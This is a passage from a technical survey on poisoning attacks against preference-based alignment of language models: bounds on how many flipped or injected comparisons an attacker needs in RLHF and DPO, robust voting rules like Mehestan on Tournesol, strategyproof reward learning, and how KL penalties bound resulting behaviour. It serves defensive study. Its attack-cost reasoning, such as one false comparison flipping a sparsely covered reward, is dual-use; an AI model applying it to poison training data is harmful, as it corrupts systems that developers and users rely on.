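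Most of the resistance to manipulation in this case comes from honest comparisons. The influence bound leaves them out, and its minimum is between a sixth and an eighth of the number of labels an attacker must actually change wherever the target is reachable.

### Many features make flips less efficient

In the worked case every useful flip pushes in the same direction. In a real dataset the flips partly cancel, and Yang and colleagues prove two conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach a stated target exactly. One uses the coherence $c$ of the data, the largest absolute cosine between the gradient shifts of any two flips. If no shift is longer than $b$, the attack is impossible when

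$$\lVert g^\dagger \rVert^2 > b^2\big(K + c\,K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose $g^\dagger$ is ten times as long as the longest shift. Under the basic bound, the attacker must flip at least 10 labels, but if all the shifts were perpendicular, the attacker would need to flip 100. In two sets of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, Yang and colleagues measured coherences of 0.81 and 0.26, which would raise the minimum to 12 and 19. But coherence depends only on the most similar pair, so one near-duplicate in a large dataset is enough to remove the gain.

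The other condition is $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V \rVert$, where $\lVert V \rVert$ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. If the shifts had equal length and were spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, a minimum share $s$ of the labels under the basic bound would become $d s^2$. With 384 features, 1% would become 3.8%. Real features are rarely spread so evenly, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

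*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the least label flipping an attack needs, and these bounds also depend on the number of features. They hold in an idealised model where the attacker adjusts the probability that each label favours the first response, and the learner minimises the expected loss with no penalty for departing from a reference model.

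Let $\delta$ list the changes in probability that some attack makes, with one entry per comparison. These changes affect the trained reward only through the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its change. Part of $\delta$ may add nothing to that sum, and an attacker could leave it out. Write $\delta_\parallel$ for the part that matters, which is the projection of $\delta$ onto the row space of the matrix of feature differences. If cost is the total change in probability, the cheapest attack with the same result costs at least

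$$\frac{\lVert \delta_\parallel \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta_\parallel \rVert_\infty},$$

the squared length of $\delta_\parallel$ divided by its largest entry. If making only the changes in $\delta_\parallel$ keeps every probability between 0 and 1, the cost is at most $\lVert \delta_\parallel \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. Otherwise the upper bound is higher, and it can rise to the cost of the original attack. That happens whenever the original attack makes any label certain, as it does when each comparison has only one label. In simulations, however, $\lVert \delta_\parallel \rVert_1$ worked well as an upper estimate wherever it was below the original cost, and it was three to four times the lower bound.

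The projection has at most as many dimensions as there are features, so when comparisons greatly outnumber features, an attacker may be able to get the same result with far fewer label changes. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never lowers the minimum number of label changes needed to produce a given target reward, because each extra feature is another condition that the changes must meet. In one test with 160,800 comparisons and between 3,072 and 5,120 features, removing unnecessary changes reduced an attack from 5% of the labels to between 3.5% and 4%, but also made it less effective. Attacks did not shrink where features outnumbered comparisons.

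Much of this protection can disappear if training also changes the features. In the worst case, the label changes must meet only one condition, however many features the model has. Kusaka and colleagues call this case conservative because several rewards may fit the altered data equally well, and training may not produce the one the attacker wants.

### Injected comparisons, in DPO and in reward learning

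Nika and colleagues count the comparisons that an attacker must add to $\bar n$ existing ones. They also sum the loss, and they let the attacker obtain any feature difference. For DPO the number added, $m$, satisfies, apart from rounding,

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\Lambda}{0.278}\,(T - \tau)^2 - \bar n ,$$

where $T$ is the distance between the weights of the target and reference policies and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The calculation that limited $T$ above explains this form. Each comparison can offset at most 0.278 of the penalty term $\Lambda T^2$, and subtracting $\bar n$ allows for the possibility that every existing comparison already supports the target as strongly as an added one could. With no existing data, Nika and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form with a smaller tolerance, so the cost grows with the square of the distance.

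With existing data, the lower bound is often uninformative. If $\Lambda/\bar n = 0.001$, the bound is positive only for targets more than 16.7 from the reference.

The upper bounds behave differently. For reward-based training, if $w^\dagger$ are reward weights that make the target policy optimal, the attacker needs at most

$$m \;\le\; \frac{\Lambda \lVert w^\dagger \rVert^2 + 2\bar n\, \lVert w^\dagger \rVert}{0.278}.$$

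The upper bound for DPO contains the factor $\Lambda + \beta \bar n$, so it also grows with the dataset. This growth appears only in the upper bounds, which describe what is sufficient for an attack. The theorems therefore do not show that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the original dataset, although Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that.

A requirement of this kind does follow if features have length at most 1. The gradient of an added comparison is then also shorter than $2\beta$, so the bound $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ also applies to injected comparisons. If honest comparisons oppose the target, their contribution to $g^\dagger$ grows with their number. In the worked case, turning the honest answer's lead into a deficit of one point takes about 4,350 added comparisons of the same kind. For that direction alone, the lower bound of Nika and colleagues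 is negative and their upper bound is about 1.15 million.

Another of the paper's upper bounds for reward-based training replaces the weights with the KL divergence of the target policy from the reference policy. It has one term proportional to $\beta^2$ times the square of that divergence (less a tolerance) and another proportional to $\bar n$. Both terms increase when the data cover some direction poorly. Attacks in such directions can require very few label changes, so the increase shows that the bound is loose there, not that poor coverage protects the learner.

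Nika and colleagues divide their lower bound for DPO by their upper bound for reward-based training and conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to attack as the target moves away from the reference policy. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the penalty. If both methods use the same features, then $w^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, so the length of $w^\dagger$ is $\beta T$. With no existing data and no tolerance, the attacker needs $\Lambda T^2/0.278$ labels for DPO and $\Lambda \beta^2T^2/0.278$ for reward-based training. The ratio is $1/\beta^2$ at every distance $T$, or 100 when $\beta = 0.1$.

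This factor of 100 is also how much more strongly a given $\lambda$ penalises the implicit reward in DPO than the reward in a direct fit. A designer who multiplied the reward model's penalty by 100 would remove the difference. With existing data, the ratio in the theorem rises with distance but never exceeds $1/\beta^2$. The result is useful to a developer who would use the same $\lambda$ in either method, but it does not show that DPO is inherently safer.

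### Why a bound for one target is not a bound on harm

An attacker rarely needs one exact policy. In the worked case, a lead of −1 takes 1,170 flips, but any negative lead ranks the promotional answer first, and 641 flips achieve that. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful results needs only enough flips for the easiest one. The same dataset could also contain a sparse topic like the restaurant advice described earlier, where ten flips reversed the ranking. A proof that one target requires at least 585 flips would still be correct, but it would not rule out a ten-flip attack on the sparse topic.

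*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) also makes this distinction, for ordinary classifiers. It separates attacks that aim at a specific model from attacks that pursue a goal, such as lowering accuracy, which many models might satisfy. Its lower bound on the number of added data points applies to a given target model, and it leaves open how an attacker would find the best target for a goal. A defender who tests one model that causes a harm therefore learns about the number of points needed for that model, and another model may cause the same harm with fewer.

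A guarantee against the harm itself has to hold for every set of weights that would cause it, and the influence bound can provide one. In the worked case, any weights that reverse the ranking lie at least 1.24 from the clean estimate, so the attacker needs at least 100 flips whichever weights they aim for. The defence theorems of Yang and colleagues are similarly general, since they cover every set of at most $K$ flips. This generality makes the influence bound looser, and reversing the ranking in this example actually takes at least 641 flips.

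## Limits on what one person's answers can change

The bounds so far are stated in terms of comparisons, but one person can supply many of them. A person who supplies $m$ comparisons and flips them all can move the penalised estimate by up to $mB/(n\lambda)$. With $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, an annotator who supplies 10 comparisons can move the reward weights by at most 0.01, but the limit for one who supplies 5,000 is 5, which is enough to reverse almost any preference. The theorem of Fageot and colleagues has the same weakness.

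A developer could cap the number of comparisons per person, but would then lose much of the honest data from the most active people. The developer could instead fit separate scores to each person's comparisons and combine the scores with a rule that limits each person's effect on the result.

### A median with a pull toward zero

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) call a voting rule $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter's entire ballot changes each option's final score by at most $L$, whatever the ballot contains and however the others vote. $F$ malicious voters can therefore move a score by at most $FL$ from what it would be without them. A voter who lies can move a score by at most $2L$ from what it would be with an honest ballot, since lying amounts to removing the honest ballot and adding a false one.

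A single voter can move the mean to any value, so the mean isn't resilient. The ordinary median withstands a hostile minority, but on a platform with far more options than its honest users can score, some options will have no honest scores, and a lone voter can decide the median for each of those. One voter can also have a large effect when many people score the same option. If 1,000 voters report 0 and another 1,000 report 1, the median is 0 (taking the value nearest zero when there is a tie), and one extra voter can move it to 1.

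Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the quadratically regularised median:

$$\mathrm{QrMed}_L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N) = \arg\min_z\; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} |z - \theta_n| .$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term penalises distance from a reference of zero, and the proof of resilience is the same as for the penalised reward estimate. The slope of $|z-\theta_n|$ is $-1$ when $z$ is below the vote and $+1$ when it is above, however extreme the vote is. At the vote itself there is a kink, where any slope between $-1$ and $+1$ counts. Removing a voter therefore changes the total slope by at most 1. Because the penalty has curvature $1/L$, this moves the minimum by at most $L$.

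When the result doesn't coincide with anyone's vote, it equals the number of votes above it minus the number below it, all multiplied by $L$. The table uses $L = 0.05$.

| Votes | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter reports 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 10 report 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 report 1, one reports 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 20 report 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 report 1, five report −100 | −19.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
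| 10 report 0, 10 report 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 report 0, 11 report 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.05 |

A lone voter who reports 100 can produce a score of only $L$. The same limit also holds back honest voters, so it takes 20 of them, all reporting 1, for the result to reach 1. If opinion is divided, with 55% reporting 1 and 45% reporting 0, it takes 200 voters.

A fixed $L$ gives less protection against a given share of hostile voters as the number of voters grows, as does a fixed penalty on a summed loss. The regularised median then approaches the ordinary median, which depends on most voters being honest.

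### Voters who score different options on different scales

Limiting each voter's influence is not enough if voters use different scales. One voter's 6 may be another's 9, and they may have scored different options. Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a second property, sparse unanimity. The definition assumes that all voters agree on the true scores, but each reports only some of them, on a private scale with its own zero point and unit. It also assumes that any two voters have both scored some pair of options whose true scores differ. A rule is sparsely unanimous if, under these assumptions, it recovers the true scores, up to a choice of scale, once enough voters have scored each option. The number required may depend on the true scores but not on who scored what.

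In an example from Allouah and colleagues, four options have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three options as −3, −2 and 0, while the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Stretching each ballot to run from 0 to 1 does not recover the correct relative scores. The first group's scores become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 0.67 and 1. The four options then average 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, but the correct scores on that scale are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that normalises each ballot separately can be sparsely unanimous.

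Their algorithm, Mehestan, starts with the same stretching. For each pair of voters, it then uses the options both have scored to calculate the factor by which one ballot would have to be stretched to match the other. It uses a robust average of these factors to set each voter's scale. Mehestan then finds a shift for each voter in the same way and takes the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each option.

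In the example, both groups have a gap of 0.67 between the second and third options, so neither group's scores need further stretching. The first group's scores are 0.33 too high relative to the second's, and Mehestan moves each group halfway toward the other. With enough voters, the final scores are −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17, and the gaps between them have the same 1:2:1 ratio as in the true scores.

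The robust average has to be resilient, or an attacker could distort other people's scales. It is a mean of values clipped to an interval around a regularised median. The interval widens as more voters take part, so with enough voters the average clips nothing and equals the exact mean. Each stage runs with a limit of $L/7$, which keeps one voter's combined effect within $L$.

Mehestan provably recovers unanimous scores if the number of people who score each option exceeds

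$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2 .$$

For the four options above and $L = 0.1$, this requirement is 1,280 people per option, which may be far more than necessary. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, using $L = 0.1$ only slightly reduced the correlation with the true scores when nobody attacked. It helped considerably against malicious voters who scored every option while honest voters scored about 8% of them. But when ballots had very few options in common, Mehestan did worse than a plain median of stretched scores.

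Real voters are rarely unanimous, so recovering the preferences of a majority would be more useful. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient rule can do this for every preference shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. This seems plausible because, when two camps are almost equal, one or two people decide which is the majority. The result would then have to jump from one camp's scores to the other's, but resilience allows so few people to make only small changes. This argument is not a proof, because a rule might avoid the jump by shrinking all its scores toward zero as the vote gets closer.

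### Use on Tournesol

Tournesol has used these methods to score YouTube videos since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the system. At the time of the revision, Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons.

The first stage fits each user's scores separately with the generalised Bradley-Terry model. The model's prior has a variance of 50, so the published bound on the effect of altering one comparison is 283 points, or 141 with the tighter constant. Either bound is too loose to offer more than minimal protection. Even after the system has put users on a common scale, many individual scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the later stages have to provide the protection.

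Tournesol aligns users' scales with a modified Mehestan. Many users have compared too few videos for the original version to work, so the 100 most active users with sufficient trust set the scale for everyone else. The system then combines the scores for each video with $L = 0.1$. It uses a regularised 20% quantile instead of the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that half the users love and half hate. At this stage, one user with full voting rights can move a video's score from zero by at most 0.1, or about 10 points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100.

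Limiting each account's influence does little if one person can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to users with email addresses from domains where fake accounts are hard to create, and users can vouch for others. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the network, however many fake accounts the user vouches for. Accounts without trust still receive small voting rights. On a video that no trusted user has rated, these rights total at most 2, so any number of fake accounts can together move its score by at most 0.2 when the system combines the scores.

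In simulations with hostile users who scored everything backwards, a small $L$ kept the final scores positively correlated with the truth even when trustworthy users were a minority. When most users were trustworthy, a larger $L$ gave more accurate scores.

### Limited influence and the incentive to lie

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Strategyproofness and limited influence don't imply each other. The ordinary median of a single score is strategyproof for voters who want the result as close as possible to their ideal, because someone who finds the median too low can't raise it by reporting a higher number. Yet one voter can move it a long way. The mean of ten scores between 0 and 1 limits each voter's influence to 0.1 but isn't strategyproof. If nine people report 0.6, a tenth who wants 0.5 gets a mean of 0.59 by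 being honest and 0.54 by reporting 0.

The regularised median has both properties when voters are deciding a single score. A voter who finds the result too low already pulls it upward with full strength, so exaggerating adds nothing. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan as a whole is strategyproof, because a ballot there also affects other people's scales.

When votes have several dimensions, voters can also misreport the direction in which they want to move the result. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) study the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes. Each voter pulls this point toward their own vote with the same force, and no minority can drag it arbitrarily far. A voter can still gain by lying. In an example with three voters, one of them reduces the distance between the result and their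 ideal by a factor of almost 1.15. The possible gain has no upper limit across all arrangements of votes, but with high probability it is bounded when there are many other voters whose votes are drawn independently from a suitably smooth distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which lying helps voters most along the most polarised dimension, and people end up ignoring the others.

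The two guarantees also differ in whom they protect against. A limit on influence holds whatever a person's motive. Strategyproofness removes the reason to lie only for people who want the system to serve their own preferences, so it doesn't stop a saboteur who wants the system to fail.

### Strategyproof reward learning and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of an annotator gaining by lying in reward learning. One annotator values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, a system that maximises their average reward chooses A, and the first annotator gets 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the system chooses B. The first annotator then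 gets 0.75, and the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375. In the worst case, one annotator can reduce the average reward almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but that accompanies a result the annotator slightly prefers.

A strategyproof method gives annotators no incentive to misreport their preferences. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such a method's worst-case average reward with $k$ annotators is at most $1/k$ of the best achievable, however much data it has. With ten annotators, the limit is 10%.

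The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule either lets one fixed voter decide or can only choose between two options. Suppose one annotator decides and slightly prefers A to B, while the other $k-1$ put B first and A last. Choosing A satisfies one person when B would have satisfied nearly all $k$. If the method can only choose between two options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. A version of the theorem for rules that use chance extends the result to randomised policies.

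To avoid this result, they restrict the problem by assuming that rewards are linear and that the average features a policy can produce fill a box, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The second assumption is demanding for text. For example, an answer can hardly be both extremely short and extremely detailed.

The pessimistic median of maximum-likelihood estimates fits separate reward weights to each annotator's comparisons and draws a region of plausible weights around each fit. For every combination of weights from these regions, it takes the median of each weight across annotators. It then selects the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

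If the method knew each person's reported weights exactly, lying would never help. In a box, the best policy pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum depending only on the sign of the median weight. If that sign agrees with an annotator's true preference, the annotator already has the best outcome for that feature. If it disagrees, no report from that annotator can change it. Estimation error complicates this, because noise may change a sign by accident and a lie might then pay. The possible gain for annotator $i$ is at most of order

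$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is here the number of comparisons per annotator. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if that person's comparisons cover any possible policy poorly. Guarantees on reward usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead the system to any other policy, so this one needs coverage of them all.

The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a sum of two terms, of order

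$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \quad\text{and}\quad k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

with the second multiplied by a factor for coverage of the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which makes eight times as many in total. The factor $k$ remains even if all annotators have identical preferences.

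The first term depends on a lemma that the median of many people's weights converges to their average. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many annotators there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the median rule sets it to −1, which gives an average reward of −0.23 from that feature. Setting it to 1 would give 0.23. The method therefore can't be relied on to approach the best policy when a minority cares much more than the majority.

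Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find the same weakness in another strategyproof method. They set aside estimating preferences and assume linear rewards without the box. One way to remove the incentive to exaggerate is to settle each question the system will face by a vote that counts which answer people prefer but not how strongly. A special case is to pick a person at random for each question and follow their choice. This can lose almost all of the achievable welfare if a small group cares intensely and the majority mildly disagrees. On four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people about language-model answers, it lost only a limited fraction, but some people were still worse off than if the system had answered at random.

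Wojtowicz and colleagues also show when ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. If training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, a model fitted to everyone's pooled labels has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen annotator on each question. Annotators who always choose the answer they prefer then gain nothing by lying, because their honest labels already have the greatest possible effect. But an annotator who would honestly choose an answer 60% of the time gains by choosing it every time. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of variable choice, so annotators have an incentive to exaggerate wherever it holds.

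Payments are another way to reward honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others, to resource allocation based on preference feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment schemes assume a single round of feedback, and that workers who keep returning can also lie to gain influence over later rounds.

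## From a bounded reward to bounded behaviour

An influence bound limits how far false comparisons can move the learned reward. Users see only the answers of a policy trained on that reward, and a very small change in the reward can change those answers completely.

### How a tiny change reverses a choice

Suppose the travel assistant's plain answer has a reward of 1.00 and its promotional answer has a reward of 0.99. A policy that simply maximises reward gives the plain answer every time. If an attack lowers the first reward by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the same policy gives the promotional answer every time.

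If the original scores were right, this reversal lowers the true reward by only 0.01. In general, when a learned reward is within $\delta$ of the true one for every response, the policy that maximises it gets a true reward at most $2\delta$ below the best, because a response worse than that cannot score higher than the best one under the learned reward. But the influence bound limits only the distance from the clean estimate, which may be far from the true reward. In an earlier example, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ shrank a true gap of 1.386 to 0.240. An attack that then moves the gap by 0.25 can reverse the ranking, and the policy chooses a response whose true reward is 1.386 lower.

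Distance between rewards can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to research on when learned rewards are reliable, notes that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank every pair of policies in opposite order. For example, multiplying any reward by a tiny number gives a reward that is close to its own negative. Two rewards can also be very far apart and rank every pair the same way, as when one is a thousand times the other. A guarantee about behaviour needs a scale for judging whether a difference in reward is large or small, and the KL temperature $\beta$ provides one.

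### What the KL penalty guarantees

Let $r$ and $r'$ be two rewards that differ by at most $\delta$ on every response. Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, so

$$\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{r'}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - r'(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{Z_r(x)}{Z_{r'}(x)} .$$

The first term on the right is at most $\delta/\beta$ in size. The factor $Z_r(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, so changing every reward by at most $\delta$ changes $\log Z_r(x)$ by at most $\delta/\beta$. The log-probability of any response therefore changes by at most $2\delta/\beta$.

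Reward gaps give a slightly tighter bound. Let $w$ be the largest change in the gap between any two responses to the same prompt, which is at most $2\delta$. Adding a constant to every response's reward does not change the policy, so the log-probabilities change by at most $w/\beta$. The same argument applies to any set of responses, such as all those that promote a hotel, and shows that the change in reward multiplies or divides the set's odds by at most $e^{w/\beta}$. In the travel example, $w = 0.02$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the plain answer's share falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, instead of from 100% to zero.

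The cost of using the wrong reward also has an exact form. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, and score each policy by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Writing $r^*$ in terms of its own best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, turns this score into

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_{r^*}(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{r^*}\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A policy $\pi$ therefore falls short of the best one by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from it. If the learned reward gets no gap wrong by more than $w$, that divergence is at most $w^2/(8\beta^2)$, and the loss is at most

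$$\min\left(w,\; \frac{w^2}{8\beta}\right).$$

For small errors the loss is quadratic, so halving the error quarters the limit.

In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues prove the matching inequality for log-linear DPO. If features have length at most 1, the KL divergence between two policies is at most half the squared distance between their weights. The inequality can be loose because it allows for answers to the same prompt to have features that point in opposite directions, and real answers to the same prompt probably have much more in common.

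### One attack, from labels to behaviour

We can now chain the two bounds. Suppose an attacker flips 1% of the labels, the KL temperature is 0.1, and the feature difference between any two responses to a prompt has length at most 1. The influence bound then limits the change in any reward gap to at most $\epsilon B^2/\lambda = 0.01/\lambda$. The table's example is a harmful answer that the model would give 1% of the time after training on clean data. The last column gives an upper bound on the loss in the penalised objective, treating the clean estimate as the true reward.

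| Penalty $\lambda$ | Largest change in a gap | Largest factor on the odds | Highest chance of the harmful answer | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.013 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 28 | 22% | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 1 |

The penalty of 0.01 was chosen earlier so that flipping 1% of the data could not change any gap by more than a point. At this KL temperature, behaviour can still change almost completely within that limit. The factor on the odds, $e^{\epsilon B^2/(\lambda\beta)}$, depends on the two penalties only through their product. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would bring the last row's factor back to 2.72. A designer therefore needs to know $\beta$ to choose a $\lambda$ that limits what the model will do.

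The comparison with people's true preferences must also include the fidelity error. In the earlier case, 80% of people prefer the better of two responses, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the reference reward is zero. The true gap is 1.386, the clean estimate is 0.897, and flipping 10% of the labels lowers the estimate to 0.583. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the better response would appear 94% of the time under the true reward, 86% under the clean estimate and 76% after the attack. The loss is 0.023 before the attack and 0.086 after it.

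### Pulling the reward or pulling the policy

The KL penalty and the pull toward a reference reward both keep the system near something trusted, but in different ways. The KL penalty has the same effect as adding $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and an entropy bonus to the reward. Preference data cannot alter the $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ term.

Regularization toward a reference reward has less effect where comparisons are plentiful and informative, because the curvature of the data loss opposes it. The strength of regularization toward a reference policy does not depend on how often, if ever, annotators have compared a response. This regularization also leaves the balance between honest and false evidence unchanged, since $\beta$ divides the whole estimated gap.

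The reference policy and the reference reward also protect against different behaviour. Suppose one harmful response has probability $p$ under the reference policy and all other responses have equal reward. To reach a probability of one half, the harmful response needs a reward advantage of about $\beta \ln(1/p)$ when $p$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, this is 1.38 for a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times and 0.46 for one it gives 1% of the time. A response it already gives half the time needs no advantage. Only a reference reward can penalise harmful responses that the reference policy already gives often.

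A KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward is unbounded. Heavy-tailed rewards take extreme values much more often than exponentially distributed ones. For such rewards, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^2$. Rewards above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, adding 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

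If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, such a policy may be no better for people than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 0.026 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13. They note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. The penalised linear reward is bounded even if an attacker chose every label, as long as the features have limited length.

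### The KL penalty as a game

A KL penalty can also be read as insurance against errors in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that maximising a regularised objective has the same value as a game against an imaginary adversary who rewrites the reward. For one prompt and a KL penalty, their result takes the form

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\} = \min_{r'} \Big\{ \max_y r'(y) + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta}\big] - 1\Big) \Big\}.$$

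On the right, the adversary replaces $r$ with $r'$ to make the best attainable reward as low as possible. The second term penalises this change, and the penalty grows exponentially as the adversary lowers a response's reward below its original value. Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the reward the adversary chooses.

That optimality means little when the model gives only one response, because the adversary's best choice is to give every response the same reward, $\beta \log Z$, and every policy is optimal for a constant reward. The result is more informative in problems with many steps, where the adversary's reward varies with the state.

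A more useful guarantee comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, who describe the set of altered rewards that a regularised policy can withstand. Let $r$ be the learned reward and $r'$ the true one. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta}\big] \le 1, \quad\text{then}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

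The true reward is then at least the value of the regularised objective, which a designer can calculate. With a larger $\beta$, the guarantee covers a larger set of errors.

Under the condition, the learned reward may overrate any one response by at most $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is again the response's probability under the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the learned reward may overrate a one-in-a-million response by one point if it underrates the others by about 0.002, but it may not overrate that response by two points. An attacker who flips labels has no reason to make the learned reward satisfy the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover poisoned data without a separate bound on the reward.

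The adversary in this game can alter the reward of a thoroughly tested response as easily as that of an untested one, if the reference policy produces both equally often. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead use an adversary that looks for a reward that fits the recorded comparisons but makes the policy score poorly against a baseline. This adversary therefore concentrates on responses about which the data provide little information. For practical use, they reduce the game to DPO plus a term that trains the model to imitate good responses. They prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy the data cover well.

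In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) dispute how widely this guarantee applies. The guarantee assumes that the set of available policies is convex, which is not true of language models, and the paper constructs a non-convex case in which the combined loss fails.

### Low average error, high regret

Every guarantee about behaviour so far assumes a limit on the reward error for every response. Ordinary reward learning limits only the average error on responses like those in the dataset. An example from Huang and colleagues shows how little a limit on average error can guarantee about behaviour.

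A model has four possible answers to one prompt. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two unusual answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a useless answer otherwise, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One unusual answer has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the designer does not know which. There is a substantial chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one.

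With $n = 1{,}000$, the learned reward is wrong only on the two unusual answers, so its average error under the reference policy is 0.001. But at $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless unusual answer 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of about 0.02. Even the untrained reference policy earns 0.25, and always giving the safe answer would earn 0.5. The shortfall from a better policy is called regret, and compared with always giving the safe answer it is 0.48. A higher $\beta$ reduces the regret, but at the best value it is still about 0.03.

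An attacker could cause this failure on purpose. If no honest comparison involves either unusual answer, one false comparison that ranks the worthless answer above the good one is enough to select the wrong reward.

Coverage determines when average accuracy is enough. Let $e$ be the error in the learned reward. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

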